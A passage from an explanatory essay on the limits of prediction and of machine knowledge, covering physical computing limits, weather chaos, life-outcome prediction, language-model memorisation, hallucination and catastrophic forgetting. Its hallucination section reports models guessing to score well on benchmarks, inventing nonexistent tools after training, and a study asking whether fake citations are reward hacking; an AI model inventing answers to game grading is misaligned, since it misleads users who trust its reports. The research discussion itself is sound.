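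Lloyd calculated the physical limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. A computer with energy $E$ can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations a second, however it divides the work among its parts. If all of the kilogram's mass counts as usable energy, the limit is $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations a second. Lloyd estimated the computer's maximum memory at about $2.1\times10^{31}$ bits by treating the litre as full of radiation.

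| | Physical limit | Hardware today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per bit | $2.9\times10^{-21}$ J to erase one | $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-13}$ J to switch a gate | 35,000 to 35 million times |
| Memory, 1 kg in 1 litre | $2.1\times10^{31}$ bits | $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits (a laptop with 2 terabytes) | about $10^{18}$ times |
| Speed, 1 kg | $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations a second | very roughly $10^{19}$ (one AI chip, counting each sum as a thousand logical steps) | about $10^{31}$ times |

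Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, which would run at nearly 600 million degrees. Removing its errors could take about $4\times10^{26}$ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. A less extreme version of his design stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter and performs about $10^{40}$ operations a second, still about $10^{21}$ times more than the AI chip in the table.

The speed of light is the only limit of this kind that engineers already have to plan around. Light travels ten centimetres in one tick of a three-gigahertz processor. The speed of light also limits what a machine can observe. Light from Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth, so no machine on Earth can yet have observed what happened there a minute ago.

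Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to the whole universe and concludes that it can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations since it began. Trying every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices, as in the hospital rota problem, would take more than that. Physical limits therefore rule out brute-force solutions to some problems of quite ordinary size, but they still allow far more computation than today's machines can do.

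### Chaos and the weather

Better computers help less when small errors grow quickly. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states drift apart exponentially until they have no more in common than two states picked at random. If the error doubles every $T_2$ days, starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and becomes intolerable at $\Delta$, the forecast fails after

$$t = T_2 \log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

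Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every 1.5 days and starts at a thousandth of what is tolerable. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the forecast stays usable for about 15 days. If engineers made every instrument a thousand times more accurate, they would gain only another 15 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error about $10^{73}$ times smaller than the tolerable one.

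Estimates of the doubling time for weather vary. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives 1.5 to 2 days for the fastest-growing errors, and *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives 2 to 3 days. With a doubling time of three days, the forecast in the example would last 30 days instead of 15.

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather can be predicted only so far ahead, even if forecasters keep improving their measurements. The account above implies no such limit. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, but errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds faster still. Errors at each scale spread to the next larger scale. Two almost identical states of the atmosphere would therefore become completely different within a time that "cannot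 be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows how this can happen. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat each box as uniform inside. Suppose that a model with perfect observations can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the errors that remain are smaller and double twice as fast, so the gain is only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

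$$7\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots\right)=14 \text{ days}$$

Infinitely small boxes would only double the original range. Palmer adds that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way, and he links the question to an open problem about whether their solutions always stay smooth. Genewein and colleagues list a recent AI-built proof that solutions can break down in one version of that problem, but the proof does not show how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere.

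The two-week limit is approximate. Simulations that include small storms have put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The limit applies to the weather on particular days. Seasonal differences can be predicted much further ahead, for example that next July in Madrid will be hotter than next January.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they tested whether a slightly different description of the starting atmosphere would have given a better forecast. They ran the model, compared its forecast with the actual weather, traced the error back through the network, and adjusted the starting state to reduce it, repeating this many times.

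The adjustments to the starting state were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. The smallest reduction among the 732 cases was 77%. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim optimised the starting state over 32 days. Those forecasts stayed practically useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than unadjusted ones for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, although they should not exist if Lorenz's argument is read strictly.

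When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments were evidently compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this directly on 36 dates in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the error over ten days by 79%, while adjusting only the model's weights reduced it by 76%. A good fit to past weather therefore does not show that the corrected starting state is closer to the truth, and they now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result reflects a longer limit on prediction or overfitting.

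AI weather models may also be poorly suited to testing Lorenz's limit. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the starting error by a factor of 1,000. The small errors grew explosively in a physics-based model, as Lorenz expected, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four more recent models.

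Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast events. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version that advances a day at a time was skilful for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect, while the hourly version showed something like it but was skilful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own errors have more chances to build up. They found cleaner evidence in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables mostly lacked the effect even at the shortest time step, whereas networks trained on all the variables showed rapid error growth and forecast the slow ones worse.

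Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that small errors may instead matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. The evidence so far doesn't show which reading is right. But if Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a model that leaves out the fast events can't show the limit those events place on prediction.

Machines have also predicted the weather better than pessimists expected. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, partly because they learn the average effect of small events without tracking each one. By one older estimate, forecasting from past records alone would have needed $10^{30}$ years of data.

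### Chance, secrets and forecasts that people hear

Some events seem to have no earlier cause that a machine could measure. Quantum mechanics gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour, but two atoms in identical states can decay at different times. A few physicists favour theories in which hidden facts determine the moment of decay. In the best-known of these, nobody can learn enough about the hidden facts to predict the decay better than quantum mechanics does. The decay of a large number of atoms is still predictable. In a sample of $10^{20}$ atoms, the number that decay in one half-life will typically differ from half by about one part in ten billion.

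Other facts are settled, and somebody knows them, but the machine cannot access them. Wolpert gives the example of a scientist who has a video of a falling tree but cannot read it because it is encrypted, and so has not observed the fall. No amount of computing can break one kind of code, in which two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once. An intercepted three-letter message could then equally well be "YES" or "RUN", since some key produces each. Most secrets are less safe than this, because purchases, movements and messages reveal a good deal.

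A forecast can also change what it forecasts. Suppose a navigation app predicts a delay of $x$ minutes on a bridge, and some drivers who see the prediction take another route, so the actual delay is $30-\tfrac12x$ minutes. With no forecast, the delay would be 30 minutes. If the app predicts 30, enough drivers avoid the bridge to cut the delay to 15, but if it predicts 20, the delay is 20 and the forecast is correct.

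In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true in this way if people's response to it changes smoothly and stays within limits. But the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and a forecast that comes true can still do harm. Predicting a bank run, for example, can cause one. Wolpert also argues that a prediction can take account of its own effect, and notes that engineers routinely design control systems that do so.

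Smoothness matters because a yes-or-no forecast may be wrong whichever answer the machine announces. If Carla has decided to do the opposite of whatever the machine tells her she will do at lunch, any prediction it tells her will be wrong. The machine could still write down its prediction and show it to her afterwards.

### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives. The organizers gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 families from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: school grades, perseverance ("grit"), material hardship, eviction,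 and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back three-eighths of them for the final scoring and used the rest for a running leaderboard. They measured accuracy by

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction, and $\bar y$ the average among the families whose outcomes the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving everyone the average scores about 0.

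The best score was about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and around 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The teams used many machine-learning methods, but the best of them did only slightly better than a simple regression that used three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

These scores do not prove that lives are unpredictable, because a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and a survey leaves out most of what happens in a home. To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They distinguish two kinds of error. The first would remain even with unlimited families, because the variables do not capture everything that matters. For example, data that stop when the child is nine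 cannot include a parent's illness when the child is twelve. The second comes from having too few families to learn from, and a stronger model or a larger sample can reduce only this kind.

Richer records do help predict some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a network similar to a language model on detailed Danish registers of health, work and income. It predicted who would die within four years better than the methods they compared it with. It scored about 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which still left much unexplained. Death and school grades are different outcomes, and the two studies' scores are not comparable.

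Such studies also have to wait for people to grow older, in this case until the children were fifteen. Simulation can replace some of this waiting, as when engineers calculate how a bridge will age, but not all of it. A machine could choose better materials for a new hip implant and run harsher tests to better predict whether it will last twenty years, but it would still need to check that prediction against implants that people have worn.

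### A world bigger than the learner

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed draw a general conclusion from limits like these, which they call the big world hypothesis. The overview of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it this way: the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations.

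One reason for a machine to keep learning is that the world changes. Their hypothesis gives another, which would apply even if the world stayed the same. Suppose a delivery robot can remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets, and the map never changes. While the robot works in the harbour district, it should remember the streets there. When it moves to the old town, it should replace them with the old town's streets. No fixed choice of 100 streets would serve it as well, so it does better by learning and forgetting for as long as it works. The same could hold for a much larger system, because its world includes people and other machines, some as complicated as itself.

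How much this matters depends on the job. If the robot only serves 80 streets, it can learn them once and stop. It could also carry a complete map on a memory card and look up each street when it needs it, which is roughly what a frozen model does when its harness fetches documents. Looking things up works well for facts that someone has already written down, but less well for a skill, such as getting a trolley over a particular kerb in the rain, which the robot may have to practise.

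## How much do today's models know, and can they tell when they do not know?

Before a harness looks anything up, a language model has only what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. Learning that the Danube flows into the Black Sea makes small changes to a large number of weights, and training on sentences about other rivers and seas changes many of the same ones. The trained model can name the right sea, but nobody can point to the place where that fact is stored, as they could with a row in a database.

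### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the total. (This is a different Morris from the one behind the levels of AGI.) They trained small models on strings of random tokens, a token being a word or piece of a word. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits of information. Random strings contain no patterns, and a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. The amount memorised is

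$$\text{mem} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\theta)$$

where $H(X)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the data $X$, and $H(X\mid\hat\theta)$ is the number needed with the help of the trained model $\hat\theta$. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, one bit per token is enough instead of 11, so it has memorised 10 bits of each.

As the researchers added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at roughly 25 million bits. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

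For a model with a trillion weights, this gives

$$10^{12} \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 3.6\times10^{12} \text{ bits} = 450 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That would fit on a laptop. It is about 18 times the size of English Wikipedia's compressed text, but it is a tiny part of all recorded data. In 2018 the market research firm IDC forecast that the world would create or copy 175 zettabytes in 2025, about 400 billion times as much, although most of that is video, duplicates and data that people soon delete. Even the training text is too large for a model to memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token.

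The 450 gigabytes is a rough figure. The largest model in the random-string experiments had about 20 million weights, so applying their result to a trillion weights means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Other tests give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight from tests with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 with random labels. For a trillion weights, those values would give 250 and 100 gigabytes.

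Facts take up less space than text. A birthday is one of 365 days, which takes about 8.5 bits to store, so the birthdays of eight billion people would take about 8.5 gigabytes, not counting the names. But models learn facts slowly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

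A model that has reached its memory capacity can still learn. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual examples and began to generalise, storing patterns that many examples share. For example, a model that has learned to add doesn't have to store individual sums. Generalising doesn't help with facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday.

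A model may also store a fact without being able to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests the same fact with its original surrounding text, as a plain question, as a multiple-choice question, and with the two halves of the relation swapped. A model that completes the original sentence but fails the plain question has stored the fact but can't recall it. The paper concludes that recall, rather than storage, is now the bottleneck.

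### Tests of stored knowledge

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know without any search tool. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For example, when a model is asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong.

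The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades the answers, and the score is

$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where $c$ counts correct answers, $p$ partly correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions. A wrong answer therefore costs as much as a right one earns, and an abstention costs nothing. The hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

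When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that always abstained would have come fourth, a flaw that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A year later the scores were much higher. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures and the definitions above are enough to work out how some of the models got their scores:

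| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable gave the most correct answers of any model tested, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time. Carbon did so 11% of the time and ranked first despite giving fewer correct answers. In 2025, Haiku also outscored GPT-5 with fewer than half as many correct answers.

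In April 2026, on the older question set, Artificial Analysis put the best accuracy at 57% and the lowest hallucination rate at 17%. By November, the best accuracy was 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is more impressive because version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy. None of these percentages measures the share of all human knowledge that a model has, since the questions were included because models found them hard.

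SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran it on four models from late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score when the benchmark was released. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test made of questions that many users care about. Wikipedia supports every answer, so when a model gets a question wrong, the answer was probably still in its training data.

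### Why models make things up

According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and all three were wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A paper of the same name, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), offers a theory of them. The first half of the theory explains why the initial stage of training produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

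It uses an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The number of facts that appear only once can therefore be used to estimate how many are missing altogether, though the model may well remember some of the facts that appear once.

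A model fresh from this first stage has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies a date, and 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, with $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is almost certainly at least

$$\text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of once-only facts, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible wrong answers, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the bound is about $20 - 0.5 - 1.5 = 18\%$, less $\delta$. For capital cities, which appear in the text again and again, sr is close to zero and the theorem predicts no errors.

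A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The first stage of training pushes the model's calibration error, $\delta$, towards zero, because a model that matches the frequencies in its training text gets a lower penalty. But a model calibrated in this sense writes a date after "was born on" as often as people do in that text, even when it does not know the right date. To avoid errors, it would have to abstain more often than they do.

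Hallucination is therefore avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and said "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes a similar point about the limits that follow from Turing's work: a program that may abstain can avoid wrong answers, but leaves some questions unanswered.

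### What the grading rewards

Developers train models further before release, partly to reduce hallucination. The second half of the theory explains why this doesn't finish the job. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score of guessing is

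$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is better than abstaining if $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty $L$ | Guess if $p$ exceeds | Expected score at $p=30\%$ | Expected score at $p=80\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so developers who select models for accuracy also favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but it answered nearly everything and got over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. An AI that helps someone revise for a quiz can reasonably guess more often than one that looks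 up the load limit of a lift.

Their 2026 experiment tested a simple remedy on the four models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The remedy therefore lowers GPT-5's score on a leaderboard that measures only accuracy, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer carries a 1-point penalty.

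This is good evidence that models can partly tell when they don't know, since disagreement between two answers was a useful warning. But they use that information badly. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the remedy still guessed so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time.

Later training seems to be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but less so after developers train them to follow instructions and please human raters. These models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results teaches a model to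 always produce something. It cites one case where training on school mathematics made a model more likely to invent tools that do not exist, and another where extra reasoning led models to make up missing information instead of declining to answer.

The theory has gaps, some of which its authors concede. Books and articles are mentioned in many places, so few of them should be facts that appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2024 theory on which this one builds defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents contain, so a model that repeats an error from Wikipedia does not count as hallucinating. The newer version assumes error-free training text, although real training text contains errors.

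It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from inability. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing requests for obscure but real sources with requests that have no true answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience fell after a prominent test began to penalise guessing, which fits the incentive explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models changed in many other ways over the same year.

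### What search can repair

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date at which its training text ends. Without outside help, a model with a cut-off in March can't know who won an election in June. It may also know little about February, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards. AA-Omniscience hardly tests knowledge of recent events, since fewer than 2% of its questions depended on information first published in 2025 when it came out late that year.

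Retrieval can give a model information from after its training cut-off. The harness sends a query to a search engine or a document store and puts the retrieved passages into the context, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval also helps with facts that appear only once in the training data, because a search engine can find a birthday in a single obituary. It can reach private files that no developer could have trained on, and it lets the user check the source.

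A model still needs knowledge of its own to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar acronym, which a model has to understand before it can search for the right thing. A model that misjudges what it knows will also search when it doesn't need to, or fail to search when it should. If the search finds nothing, grading by accuracy still rewards a guess. Some errors aren't caused by missing documents. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Another DeepSeek model, which spelled the word out letter by letter, counted correctly.

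A search engine can't find what nobody recorded, such as an unlisted birthday or a reason a committee gave only in conversation. What it does find can also be wrong. If a newspaper misprints a birth date and twenty websites copy it, a search returns 21 pages that agree. A careful system could trace the copies back to the newspaper, but it would need independent evidence, such as a birth certificate, to discover the mistake.

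Some knowledge is never written down because the people who have it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A piano tuner can describe the order in which she tightens the strings, but a pupil who reads her description will still need months of practice before he stops overshooting the pitch. Video and sensors might capture part of what she does, but probably not all of it.

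## Why does a trained model stop learning, and why does further training make it forget?

A piano tuner's pupil improves because each attempt changes his brain a little. A released language model stays the same with use because its developer has chosen to switch off the training algorithm, which could otherwise keep adjusting the model's weights after every conversation.

Developers have good reasons not to let a trained model keep learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) points out that hostile users could teach such a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that training a finished network on new data usually works badly, because the new data have either too much effect or too little. Developers who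 want to add a lot of material therefore tend to discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

If training simply continues, the network may lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Over a longer time it may also lose the ability to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

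### How new training overwrites old

A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. It takes two inputs and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Task A is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, 1), and task B is to output 0 when they are (1, 0).

Suppose both weights start at zero and the network trains on A. Both inputs are 1, so the algorithm raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5. Then the network trains on B. The second input is now 0, so $w_2$ has no effect on the output and the algorithm doesn't change it. The algorithm lowers $w_1$ to 0, which solves B, but the output for A drops from 1 to 0.5.

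The network had room for both tasks, because the weights (0, 1) solve A and B together. The algorithm missed them because the data for B contain no sign that A also depended on $w_1$. If the old example comes back from time to time, the algorithm finds them:

| Training step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
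| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A again | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B again | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error on A, and after ten rounds the output for A is 0.999.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it forgot how to add 1 as it learned to add 2. Children do not forget in this way, so the result cast doubt on such networks as models of the mind. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) still describes continual learning as natural for the brain and very hard for artificial networks.

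Researchers describe the difficulty as a trade-off between stability (keeping what the model has learned) and plasticity (being able to learn more). A frozen model is stable but learns nothing new. A model that fits its latest example exactly may keep little of what it learned before.

### Three remedies and their costs

The remedy in the table, called replay, is to store old examples and mix them with the new ones, so that the algorithm searches for weights that suit both. It works well, but Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that the amount of stored data and the time spent replaying it grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The developer also needs permission to keep the data, which may be a problem with medical records. Some systems avoid storage by training a second network to produce imitation examples,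 but that network must itself retain the old tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted a method that needs no old data. Their elastic weight consolidation makes it harder to change the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, the algorithm minimises

$$E(w)=E_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2$$

$E_B$ is the error on task B alone. $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value at the end of training on A. $F_i$ estimates how quickly performance on A gets worse when that weight moves, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. This is like attaching each weight to its old value with a spring, with stiffer springs for the more important weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough to estimate $F_i$ for its networks.

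Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding all weights in place with equal strength protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When some weights were held more strongly than others, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest increase in errors.

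They then trained an agent on ten Atari video games in turn, giving it up to one point per game for reaching human level. Without the springs, the agent's total score stayed below one because it never played more than one game well. With them, it learned several games but still scored less than ten separate networks would have. It also had other help, including short-term replay within each game and a few weights reserved for each one.

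One weakness of the method is that its formula has only one number for each weight, so it cannot express that lowering $w_1$ does no harm to task A if $w_2$ rises by the same amount. In the two-weight network, task A depends equally on both weights, so their springs are equally stiff. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and $\lambda$ are all 1 and $E_B$ is half the squared error, training on B ends at (0.25, 0.5). The network then outputs 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so it has solved neither task. A table of the relations between every pair of weights would solve this example, but *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, notes that the table's size is the square of the number of weights. A model with a trillion weights would need $10^{24}$ numbers.

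The example is unusually hard because only one pair of weights solves both tasks. Large networks usually have many solutions, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect one of them to be near the old weights. But they found that adding noise to weights the method had classed as irrelevant made the agent play worse. They concluded that the method underestimated the chance that those weights mattered.

A third remedy gives each task its own part of the network. Progressive networks freeze everything learned so far and add new units for each new task. The old weights never change, so the network cannot forget, but it grows with every task. Other designs divide a network of fixed size among the tasks, and it eventually runs out of capacity for new ones. Both approaches need a way to choose the right part for each input, which is hard when nothing signals that the task has changed. Small add-on modules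 for language models apply the same idea with fewer added weights.

### Two memory systems

In 1995, the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores a new experience in a pattern of activity that overlaps little with others. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. Over time, the hippocampus replays its memories to the neocortex, mixed with other experiences.

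A new employee, for instance, can remember on Tuesday where a colleague sat on Monday, but she may need months to develop a sense of how the office works. The theory also fits evidence from people with damage to the hippocampus, who often keep their older memories but have great difficulty forming new ones.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues based their method on a different mechanism, in the neocortex. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its brain cells grow larger and stay larger for months while it learns other things. When experimenters shrink those connections, the mouse loses the skill.

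A frozen model with a notebook has something like the fast system. It can save a fact at once without disturbing other facts, but nothing later moves the fact into the weights. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. The brain shows that a learning system can combine quick storage with slow change, though people also forget a lot. The brain is weaker evidence for any particular algorithm, since replay and the springs both have biological precedents and serious drawbacks.

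### Losing the ability to learn

Forgetting matters more because a network's ability to relearn what it has lost also declines, according to Amii, the Canadian institute where Rich Sutton is a fellow. Sutton and his co-authors demonstrated this decline in the 2024 study led by Shibhansh Dohare.

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which can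 only add up weighted pixels.

In another test, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, then more, up to 100, while still practising the old ones. At first it was more accurate than a new network trained from scratch at each stage, but by the end it was 5% less accurate. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk improved for about 3 million training steps, but then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

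Dohare and colleagues found that, alongside the decline, the networks' weights grew larger, which tends to slow learning, and many units came to duplicate one another. Other units became "dead", meaning that they output zero for every example. This can happen because the most common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Small changes to a dead unit's weights don't affect the error, so the algorithm stops changing them. In one experiment with scrambled digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

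Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the least useful units. It keeps a running score for each one:

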